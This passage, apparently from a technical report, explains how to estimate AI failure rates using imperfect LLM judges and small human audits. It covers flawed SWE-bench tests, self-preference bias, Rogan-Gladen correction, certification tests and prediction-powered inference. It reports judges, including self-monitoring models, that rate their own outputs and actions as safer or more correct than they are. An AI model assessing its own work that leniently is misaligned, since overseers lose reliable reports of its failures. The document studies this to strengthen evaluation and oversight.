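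An evaluator can correct for verification bias by having people label a random sample of the unflagged outputs. In the invented example, a sample of 1,000 of the 9,100 unflagged outputs would contain about 11 failures. Scaling up the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 11 in 1,000 gives between 50 and 178 failures among all the unflagged outputs, which puts the screening judge's sensitivity between 53% and 80%. That range is wide for 1,000 extra labels, but without them the evaluator could not rule out a sensitivity of 5%.

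### Software tests that reject correct work

Software tests still depend on judgement, because a test only checks what its author thought of checking. It can pass a faulty program or fail a correct one, even when it gives the same result every time.

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for AI systems that write software. Each task gives the system a problem report from a real open-source project and the code as it was before the developers fixed the problem. The system writes a change to the code, called a *patch*, which counts as correct only if it passes every test in a set the system can't see. The set includes tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published the 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

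OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem report never mentions. A patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed with an import error.
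- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task did not ask for. The developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, and the task described one of them while the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

In both main cases, correct work counts as a failure, so these flaws raise f. The 59.4% counts flawed tasks, which may still accept some correct patches, so it is not a false-alarm rate. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. The best systems at the time passed 80.9% of tasks, so flawed tasks could account for most of the 19.1% they were recorded as failing.

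How often such tests reject correct work also depends on the system being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not specify, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the project's release notes. Tests with hidden requirements can therefore pass a system that saw the original fix during training and fail an equally capable system that didn't.

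OpenAI recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a separate review by engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. This audit has a gap like the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The true share of broken tasks may therefore be higher.

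The best pass rate on these 731 tasks had reached 80.3%. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, at least 14.4% must be both broken and passed. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, which was the issue the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark. On the remaining 5%, the system must have met requirements that were missing from the task description or misstated there, by luck, good guessing or memory.

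### Software tests that accept wrong work

Tests that check too little instead let faulty patches pass, which lowers s. Researchers can't find these errors by auditing recorded failures, so they have to examine the patches that passed.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, retested patches from three AI coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed.

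Wang and colleagues then had a language model write new tests to find differences in behaviour between each passing patch and the developers' own fix. The tests found differences for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. One task concerned a geometry function that wrongly rejected coordinates as imaginary. The patch switched off the check in the situation the task described, so the function would now accept coordinates that really were imaginary. Overall, the researchers estimate that weak tests had raised the tools' success rates by just over six percentage points.

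Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *SWE-ABS*. They used language models to write stricter tests, partly by generating wrong patches that passed the existing tests and then writing tests to catch them. The 30 best systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the existing tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top system's recorded failure rate rose from 21.2% to 37.8%. If both sets of tests rejected only wrong patches, the old tests caught at most 56% of this system's failures.

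But the reference here is another set of tests, which can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by having a language model find and loosen tests that depend on details of the developers' fix. In their leading example, 25 patches failed because they did not handle a database password that was a number instead of text. The task, as printed in the paper, is to change how the program passes on the password, with no mention of numbers. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the developers' fix converts the password to text. An engineer using OpenAI's categories might say that the new test checks for something the task did not require. Whether the test has caught a missed failure or created a false alarm depends on how much a programmer should be expected to infer from the task.

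### Judges that assess their own work

When a developer uses one model both to write outputs and to judge them, the model may rate its own outputs too highly, a tendency researchers call *self-preference*. A judge may also score its own answers above other models' answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias as the gap between the judge's scores for its own answers and reference scores for the same answers.

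Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a computer can check. In one experiment, twelve language models wrote programs for 177 problems, and each then judged whether every program would pass each of 5,685 tests. The researchers ran the tests to get the right answers. For each judge, they calculated the share of missed failures, 1 − s, which is how often it passed a program on a test that the program failed. They divided this share for the judge's own programs by its average for programs from unrelated models.

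Of the twelve models, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy (97%) and by far the highest ratio (about 20, with a 95% interval from 17 to 25). If it missed 1% of other models' failures, it would miss about 20% of its own, so s would be 99% when it judged other models and about 80% when it judged itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and three models had ratios near or below 1. On a simpler test of whether models followed instructions such as avoiding commas, all but one of the judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these ratios were statistically significant.

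GPT-5's remaining mistakes might just be harder for anyone to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was smaller within the groups but still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest. GPT-5 may recognise its own work and be lenient towards it, but there could be another cause. A model that misunderstands a problem will write a program based on the misunderstanding and may then approve the program for the same reason. Either cause weakens a guarantee equally, because the guarantee depends on how many failures the judge misses.

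Self-preference is harder to measure for subjective criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would explain. The reference was the majority vote of five other models, which reduces self-preference but may reflect errors those models share.

Choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, than their accuracy would predict. Nine model judges then marked written answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy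 on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. If the models were about as accurate on the written answers, the judge missed more than half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and ranked the two models in the wrong order.

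In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of constraints for a story from a shared list and then rate each other's choices. The choices contained no prose, so writing style couldn't reveal who had made them. Self-preference disappeared, however, when the judges weren't told who had made a choice. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had really made it.

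This suggests that evaluators should hide who produced an output. But no set of story constraints is right or wrong, so a judge in this experiment could not repeat its own factual mistake. The judges in Pombal and colleagues' experiments saw no author labels either, and many still missed more of their own failures than of other models' failures. Hiding the author probably removes one source of the bias, but not the misunderstandings a judge shares with the model it is grading.

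*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer when the conversation implies they took it than when they see the same action without that context. The effect was strongest when a model acted and rated the action in the same turn. An audit that tests the judge on ready-made transcripts can therefore overestimate s for a system that monitors itself in use.

### Separating bias from noise

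*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical method for investigating why a judge and human reviewers disagree. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. They call automatic labellers *autograders*.

The method predicts each score from who gave it and what the grader was assessing. In the simplest version, a human and an autograder score answers from two systems, A and B, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each answer has an underlying value

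φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system,

where "grader" is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the human, and "system" is +1 for A and −1 for B. Cut-off points, which the method also estimates, turn φ into a score. The difference between the graders is 2β₁, and the difference between the systems, which is what the evaluator set out to measure, is 2β₂. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each number.

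The evaluator tests for self-preference by adding a term for each combination of grader and system. The term is positive if an autograder built on system A scores A's answers higher than the autograder's general strictness and A's general quality would predict. Other terms can show whether graders prefer longer answers or disagree about particular questions.

Standard measures of agreement mix these causes together. An autograder can agree poorly with a human because it is consistently strict, always scoring two points lower, or because it is off by two points in random directions. An evaluator can correct the consistent error by adding two points, but can't correct the random one that way. In one of the paper's examples, agreement between the graders was worse than chance. It rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness from the model, so most of the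 disagreement was consistent bias.

All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so the paper does not measure the accuracy of any real judge. Its method also treats human scores as a form of ground truth, so errors that people and autograders share would not appear in β₁.

When graders are compared on failure rates, the estimated difference between them can be zero even if a judge misses many failures, because its false alarms can cancel out the misses. To estimate s and f, an evaluator can instead predict the judge's label from the human label. The predicted probability that the judge marks a failure is s when the human label is "failure" and f when it is not. Adding a term for the system under test lets s and f differ between systems, so a judge that overlooks its own model's failures would have a lower s for that model.

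## Correcting a failure rate with the labeller's estimated error rates

An evaluator who has estimated a labeller's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f can use simple algebra to estimate the true failure rate θ from the recorded rate p. This estimate is often much less certain than p, because s and f come from a small audit.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Solving the recorded-rate formula, p = f + (s − f)θ, for θ gives

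θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues base their method for model judges on it. Subtracting f removes the marks that a system without failures would produce. Dividing by Youden's J, which is s − f, then scales up the remainder to allow for missed failures. The formula works only if J is above zero.

Suppose a labeller with s = 0.8 marks 300 of 10,000 outputs, or 3%. The corrected failure rate depends heavily on f:

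| False-alarm rate f | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.28% |
| 2.5% | 0.65% |
| 3% | 0% |
| 3.5% | −0.65% |

An error of half a percentage point in f can halve the corrected failure rate. An error in s matters much less here, since lowering s from 0.8 to 0.7 only raises the first figure from 1.28% to 1.47%. The estimate in the last case is negative, which is impossible for a failure rate, so evaluators usually report zero. That zero means that false alarms could account for all the marks, but the system may still fail sometimes.

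### How the audit's uncertainty reaches the result

Suppose reviewers checked 500 harmless outputs and found that the labeller had marked 10 of them as failures, so f is about 2%. They also checked 100 failures, of which the labeller had marked 80. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each estimate adds to the uncertainty about θ.

| Estimate | Its standard error | Effect on θ per point of error | Resulting standard error of θ |
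|---|---|---|---|
| p, from 10,000 outputs | 0.17 | 1/J = 1.28 | 0.22 |
| f, from 500 harmless outputs | 0.63 | (1 − θ)/J = 1.27 | 0.79 |
| s, from 100 failures | 4.0 | θ/J = 0.016 | 0.07 |

The 500 harmless outputs contribute nearly four times as much uncertainty as the 10,000 outputs in the main sample. If the three estimates are independent, their variances add up:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²,

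where θ̂ is the corrected estimate, n is the number of outputs in the main sample, m₀ the number of audited non-failures and m₁ the number of audited failures. In the example, the total standard error is 0.82 points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.9%. Collecting 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000 would only reduce the standard error to 0.80 points. To make the audit's share of the uncertainty as small as that of the 10,000 outputs, the reviewers would have to check about 6,600 harmless outputs.

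Dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 1.6 at J = 0.78, by 4 at J = 0.5 and by 25 at J = 0.2, so a weak labeller makes the estimate much less precise. In Angluin and Laird's analysis, random label flips at rate η increase the number of examples a learner needs by the same factor, with J equal to 1 − 2η. The variance formula also assumes that θ̂ changes linearly with small errors in s and f. This approximation fails if the audit is too small to rule out J = 0.

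### Lee and colleagues' interval and how to divide the audit

Lee and colleagues' paper counts correct answers instead of failures, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. In those terms, the labeller in the example has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.8. An evaluator who mixed up the conventions and used s = 0.98 and f = 20% would get a failure rate of −22%. J is 0.78 either way, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

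Their confidence interval starts from the variance formula above. An audit with no errors would make the estimated variance of s or f zero, so they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each audit count, and about two of each to the main sample. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 2.8%.

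In their simulation of a judge with s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, 200 audited outputs were enough to bring coverage close to 95% at all 21 true rates. They also tested the interval on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini judging how often each of six chatbots beat its opponents. The intervals contained the win rate from human votes between 95% and 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals this wide can separate a strong chatbot from a weak one but can't show that failures are below 1%.

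An evaluator with a fixed number of human labels also has to decide how many failures and how many non-failures to check. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that makes the interval nearly as short as possible when s and 1 − f are both close to 1. In the notation used here, it is

m₁/m₀ ≈ p/(1 − p) × √((1 − s)/f).

In the example, the rule gives about one failure for every ten non-failures. With 600 labels, that is roughly 53 failures and 547 non-failures, and the audit contributes a standard error of 0.76 points to θ, compared with 1.02 points for an equal split. The evaluator doesn't know s and f in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind.

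The evaluator has to find the failures first. If a system fails 1.28% of the time, reviewers would need to read more than 4,000 random outputs to find 53 failures. The evaluator could use known failures from another source, but only if the labeller catches those as often as it catches the system's ordinary failures.

### When human labels alone do better

If the reviewers had picked 507 outputs at random, they would have found about 500 harmless ones and six or seven failures. They could have estimated θ directly from the share of failures, with a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 points even with 10,000 extra labels from the judge, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

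Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. They compare two ways to use the same large number of human labels on random outputs. One estimates θ directly, and the other uses the labels to estimate s and f for a judge that labels an unlimited number of outputs. The judge gives the smaller variance if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [θ s(1 − s) + (1 − θ) f(1 − f)] / J².

In the example, the left side is 0.013 and the right side is 0.035, so human labels alone are nearly three times as efficient. For a judge that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, the condition gives these limits:

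| Judge's accuracy | True failure rates at which the judge helps |
|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 95% | 6.3% to 93.7% |
| 99% | 1.0% to 99.0% |

When failures and false alarms are both rare, the condition is approximately f ≤ s(2s − 1)θ. If a system fails once in 1,000 outputs and s is 0.9, the judge's false-alarm rate must be below about 0.07% for the correction to be worthwhile, and few audits are large enough to show that it is.

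None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark. Both benchmarks are much easier for judges than a test for rare failures, because the rates they measure are usually far from zero.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. When the audited outputs are chosen at random, the share of failures among them is also an estimate of the failure rate θ. Prediction-powered inference uses both this share and the judge's measured errors.

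### Testing whether failures are below a tolerance

An auditor often needs a yes or no answer to whether a system fails less often than some tolerance α. Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a test of this question. The test certifies a system only if the judge's labels are strong evidence against a failure rate of α or more:

1. People label a small random sample of outputs. The evaluator runs the judge on the same outputs and estimates s and f.
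2. The evaluator calculates what the judge would record if the system failed at exactly the tolerated rate. This is α′ = f + (s − f)α.
3. The evaluator lowers this value to allow for estimation error. For a 5% risk of a wrong certificate, the cut-off is α′ minus 1.645 standard errors. The standard error is the square root of α′(1 − α′)/n + α² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m₀.
4. The judge labels a large new sample. If it marks a smaller share than the cut-off, the evaluator certifies the system.

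Suppose the tolerance is 25%, and people label 100 outputs and find 20 failures. The judge marks 18 of these as failures and wrongly marks 8 of the other 80, so s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. A system with a true failure rate of 25% would have a recorded rate of 30%. With 10,000 judge labels, the allowance for estimation error is 5 points, so the judge must mark fewer than 25% of outputs as failures. The corrected failure rate θ must therefore be below 18.7%.

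If the evaluator knew s and f exactly, the cut-off would be 29.2%, and a corrected rate of 24.1% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate s and f the "oracle gap". They prove that, when the judge-labelled sample is large, the gap exists for any judge whose error rates the evaluator has to estimate. More judge labels don't close the gap, and a million of them would raise the cut-off in the example by less than 0.1 percentage points.

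They suggest narrowing the gap by assuming limits on s and f, for instance that s is at least 0.8. In their simulations, this helped most when there were fewer than 50 human labels. But if the assumption is wrong, the test may certify unsafe systems too often.

When a system's failure rate equals the tolerance, Feng and colleagues' condition for beating human labels alone is the same inequality that Lee and colleagues found. The condition becomes harder to meet as the system gets safer. With s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and a tolerance of 25%, it fails for systems with a true failure rate below about 18%. That limit understates the judge's usefulness, because the proof uses a more lenient cut-off for the human-only test than the paper's own procedure does. With the procedure's cut-off and 100 human labels, the normal approximation implies that the judge-based test certifies a system that fails 15% of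 the time in 81% of trials, compared with 79% for the human-only test.

In the paper's experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test clearly outperformed using human labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did even better, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their method reports s and f, which help an evaluator choose a judge. They add that the evaluator must choose using separate data, because trying several judges on the same human labels raises the risk of a wrong certificate.

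### The finite-sample claim and rare failures

Feng and colleagues say their test controls the risk of a wrong certificate in finite samples, but their theorem only limits the risk to 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. The theorem doesn't specify the term's size for a given number of labels. The error term arises because the test treats the estimates of s, f and p as normally distributed. This approximation works well in their main simulation, with 100 human labels and a tolerance of 25%, because a system near the tolerance would have about 25 failures in the audit. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures or very small audits.

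With a tolerance of 0.1%, the evaluator may be unable to calculate a cut-off for the test. If a system fails at exactly that rate, 100 randomly chosen outputs have a 90% chance of containing no failures. The estimate of s is then zero divided by zero.

If the audit contains only one failure and the judge catches it, the estimate of the sensitivity s is 1 and its estimated standard error is zero. But catching one failure out of one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 5%. If the judge also raised no false alarms in the audit, the test certifies the system when the judge marks at most 4 of 10,000 outputs as failures. If the judge's true sensitivity is 10% and it never raises false alarms, a system that fails 0.4% of the time would get about four marks. The test would certify that system 63% of the time, although it fails four times as often as the tolerance allows.

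A small audit can also mislead when failures are common. Feng and colleagues describe an audit of 25 human labels for a hate-speech classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, when the tolerance was 30%. By bad luck, the judge had wrongly marked 9 of the 17 acceptable outputs in the audit as failures, so the estimate of its false-alarm rate f was 53%. In the large sample, it marked only 45% of all outputs as failures. This made the corrected failure rate about −17%, and the classifier passed the test. A recorded rate so far below the estimated false-alarm rate should have made the evaluator suspect the audit, but it counts as strong evidence of safety in the test.

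### An exact bound when the labeller marks nothing

Feng and colleagues suggest that later versions of their test could use Clopper-Pearson bounds. When the labeller marks no outputs, an evaluator can already combine two of these bounds without a normal approximation. Because θ is at most p/s, the evaluator needs an upper bound on p and a lower bound on s, but not an estimate of f.

Suppose the labeller catches 20 out of 20 known failures and marks none of 3,000 new outputs. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the evaluator can allow 2.5% for each bound:

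- If s were below 0.025^(1/20) = 0.83, the chance of catching all 20 failures would be less than 2.5%. So s is at least 0.83.
- If p were above 1 − 0.025^(1/3000) = 0.123%, the chance of an unmarked sample would be less than 2.5%. So p is at most 0.123%.
- Therefore θ is at most 0.123%/0.83, or 0.15%.

The chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their individual risks, so the result holds with 95% confidence. The table shows how the result changes with the audit.

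| Known failures caught | Lower bound on s | Upper bound on θ from 3,000 unmarked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.48 | 0.26% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 | 0.15% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.68 | 0.18% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.27 | 0.45% |
| 100 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.13% |

Twenty known failures give most of the benefit. The evaluator can tighten the bound slightly by dividing the allowed error unequally between s and p, as long as they choose the split before seeing the results. Allowing 1% for s and 4% for p lowers the bound for 20 out of 20 from 0.148% to 0.135%.

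The 20 known failures have to be representative of the failures the system produces. If the evaluator found those 20 only among outputs the labeller had already marked, verification bias makes the bound worthless. If they come from an old collection of obviously harmful answers, s may be much lower for the subtle failures in the new sample.

The same approach works when the labeller does mark some outputs. The corrected rate rises with p and falls with s and f, so the evaluator calculates its upper limit by using an upper bound on p and lower bounds on s and f in the Rogan-Gladen formula. For the earlier example of 300 marks in 10,000 outputs, dividing the 5% error equally among the three bounds gives an upper limit of about 3.6%. The approximate interval from Lee and colleagues has an upper limit of 2.8%. The exact limit is higher partly because it allows for all three estimates being wrong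 at once in the direction that makes the corrected rate too low.

### Certifying the judge's own errors

The bound requires a lower limit on s, and some researchers have recently tried to build a judge with such a limit from the start. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* does this for filters that block malicious requests. Many language models that developers use over the internet return only a verdict, without probabilities. A developer can't make a filter built on such a model stricter by moving a threshold, but can rewrite its prompt.

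In the simpler of the paper's two procedures, an automatic tool writes N candidate prompts from training data. The developer runs each prompt on a separate set of known attacks and calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks it misses, which is 1 − s. Among the prompts whose bound is below the chosen limit, the procedure picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. To certify with 95% confidence that a single prompt misses at most 5% of attacks, the developer needs 59 attacks with none missed. With 20 candidates sharing the 5% chance of error, the number rises to 117.

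If no prompt passes, the procedure returns nothing, which counts as a success under the theorem. That is reasonable for a safety guarantee, but it means a developer could satisfy the guarantee with a procedure that never returns a filter.

The second procedure writes new prompts in response to earlier results, which could gradually fit them to the certification data. To prevent this, it first estimates a prompt's risk from training data, then checks the estimate against the protected attacks. A successful check returns only the fact that it succeeded, while a failed check returns a rounded figure and uses up part of a limited budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

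A certificate that s is at least 0.95, at 97.5% confidence, would lower the bound for 3,000 unmarked outputs to 0.13%. It would not establish the false-alarm rate. The paper guarantees only that the chosen prompt lets through nearly as many harmless requests as the best certified candidate. The gap is at most 12 percentage points with 20 candidates, 1,000 harmless test requests and a further 5% allowance for error.

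### Judges that abstain

A judge can also reduce its errors by leaving difficult outputs unlabelled. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* measures the judge's uncertainty about each verdict and accepts the verdict only if that uncertainty is below a threshold. The evaluator counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them in a calibration sample with human labels, then uses these counts to calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate of accepted verdicts.

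This bound is exact for thresholds fixed in advance, but the procedure selects its two thresholds by trying all combinations on the calibration sample. One threshold applies to the judge's first verdict and the other to its verdict after a web search. With 500 examples, there could be 250,000 pairs. For a single pair, 29 accepted verdicts without an error are enough to show an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound among 250,000 pairs raises the number of verdicts needed to 147. The paper's main procedure doesn't make this correction, but the paper also reports a conservative version that does.

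Even a valid bound on a judge's error rate covers only its accepted verdicts, the ones where it didn't abstain. Suppose a judge assesses 10,000 outputs, abstains on 400 and marks 100 of the other 9,600 as failures, and the evaluator has shown that at most 1% of its accepted verdicts are wrong. Leaving sampling error aside, at most 96 verdicts are wrong. If all 96 are missed failures, the accepted outputs contain 196 failures, or 2.0%. The bound doesn't cover the other 400 outputs, which the judge abstained on because they were hard to assess and which may fail far more often than the rest.

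An upper bound for the whole system has to count the 400 abstentions as failures until someone checks them, which gives 596 failures, or 6.0%. If people review all 400 and find 120 failures, the bound falls to 3.2%. An evaluator who drops the abstentions can report 2.0%, but only as a bound for the outputs that this judge labelled.

The exact bound for unmarked outputs also needs a consistent rule for abstentions. The evaluator can treat each abstention as a mark, both when testing the labeller on known failures and when running it on new outputs. Then s is the share of failures that the labeller does not clear. If the labeller clears none of the 20 known failures and abstains on 30 of the 3,000 new outputs, the upper bound on θ rises from 0.15% to about 1.7%. If careful reviewers read those 30 outputs and find them all acceptable, the bound returns to 0.15%.

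## Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects a judge's recorded failure rate without estimating s or f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for sciences in which a machine-learning model predicts results, such as protein structures, far more cheaply than a laboratory can measure them. For failure rates, the judge's labels are the predictions and the human labels are the measurements:

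1. The judge labels a large sample of n outputs.
2. People label an audit sample of m outputs drawn at random from the same distribution, and the judge labels these too.
3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on the audit sample from its recorded failure rate on the large sample.

Suppose the judge marks 2,780 of 100,000 outputs as failures, or 2.78%. In an audit of 1,000 outputs, people find 10 failures. The judge marks 8 of these as failures, along with 20 acceptable outputs, so its total of 28 overstates the failure rate in the audit by 1.8 percentage points. Subtracting this error gives a corrected failure rate of 2.78% − 1.8% = 0.98%.

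Write y = 1 if people label an output a failure and y = 0 if they don't, and write ŷ for the judge's label. The estimator is

θ̂ = (average of ŷ over the n outputs) − (average of ŷ − y over the m audited outputs).

The first average has expected value p and the second has expected value p − θ, so the expected value of θ̂ is p − (p − θ) = θ.

This proof doesn't use s or f, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge labels at random. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the *difference estimator*.

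*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method requires a judge that is independent of the audit labels. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 1,000 human labels, the judge will probably make fewer errors on those outputs than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. The developer can avoid this by using some of the labels for the prompt and the rest for the correction, but that leaves fewer labels for each. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) instead divide the labels into batches, train a model on all but one batch, measure its errors on the batch left out, and repeat this for every batch. In their experiments, this consistently made better use of the labels than a single split.

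### When the correction adds more noise than it removes

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one evaluation. The judge's error ŷ − y is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

v = f(1 − θ) + (1 − s)θ − (p − θ)².

The variance of the PPI estimate is

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + v/m.

The numbers in the example are those expected from a judge with s = 0.8 and f = 2% when the system fails 1% of the time. False alarms then make up 1.98% of outputs and missed failures 0.2%, which gives v = 0.0215. The variance of the human labels is θ(1 − θ) = 0.0099, less than half of v. With 1,000 audited outputs, the 95% interval from PPI runs from about 0.1% to 1.9%. If the evaluator ignored the judge and used only the human labels, which include 10 failures, the interval would run from 0.4% to 1.6%.

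When the large sample is practically unlimited, plain PPI beats human labels alone only if

p(1 − p) < 2θ(1 − θ)J.

When failures are rare and the judge marks few outputs, this means more than about half of the judge's marks have to be right. In the example, only 29% are. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judge that chose which outputs people would label had a precision of 22%.

### PPI++ and the weight of the judge

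Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fixed this problem in *PPI++* by giving the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = (average human label in the audit) + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the audit).

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The formula uses the judge's labels to correct for chance differences between the audited outputs and the large sample. Suppose the judge had marked 4% of the audited outputs as failures, but only 2.78% of the large sample. The audit would then probably contain more failures than usual by chance, so PPI++ would lower the human estimate a little.

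If the judge has labelled very many outputs, the best weight is the covariance of the two labels divided by the variance of the judge's label:

λ* = θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p)).

The value λ* equals the share of failures among marked outputs minus the share among unmarked ones. In the example, 28.8% of marked outputs and 0.2% of unmarked outputs are failures, so λ* is about 0.29. Plain PPI effectively counts every mark as a whole failure, although a mark raises the probability of failure by only 29 percentage points.

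With the best weight, the variance per audited output falls from 0.0099 to 0.0077, or by 22%. The evaluator gets the precision of 1,290 human labels for the price of 1,000. As *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes, the best weight is closely related to the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the human ones. The variance is

Var(θ̂) = θ(1 − θ)/m × (1 − ρ² n/(n + m)),

so the judge can remove at most a share ρ² of the variance, which is 0.22 here. With 100 judged outputs for every audited one, n/(n + m) is already 0.99, so further judge labels are almost worthless.

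Divekar (2026) reports this levelling-off in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. He estimated how many of the top four results in a shopping search were relevant, using 30 queries labelled by people and 60,000 labelled by Claude 3 Sonnet. PPI++ reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as having people label 18 more queries would. Claude's labels cost $946. Using only 3,000 of the queries it labelled gave nearly the same standard error and, at the same price per query, would have cost about $47.

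### Comparison with the Rogan-Gladen estimator

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that with large samples and any imperfect judge with J above zero, plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. PPI++ with the best weight has a smaller variance still, and no other well-behaved estimator can have a lower variance with the same yes-or-no labels. A yes-or-no judge divides the outputs into two groups, and one weight is enough to describe the difference between them. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, one weight may not be enough, and a more flexible model of how human labels depend on the scores can reduce the variance further.

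The table applies their formulas to the example, with 1,000 audited outputs and an unlimited number of judge labels.

| Method | Variance per audited output | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.0345 | 0.59 | 290 |
| Plain PPI | 0.0215 | 0.46 | 460 |
| Human labels alone | 0.0099 | 0.31 | 1,000 |
| PPI++ | 0.0077 | 0.28 | 1,290 |

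Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models. The audit sample was 10% of the human votes, or 41 to 49 votes per comparison. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. Intervals from plain PPI were 35 to 44 points wide, and those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which is most of the possible range.

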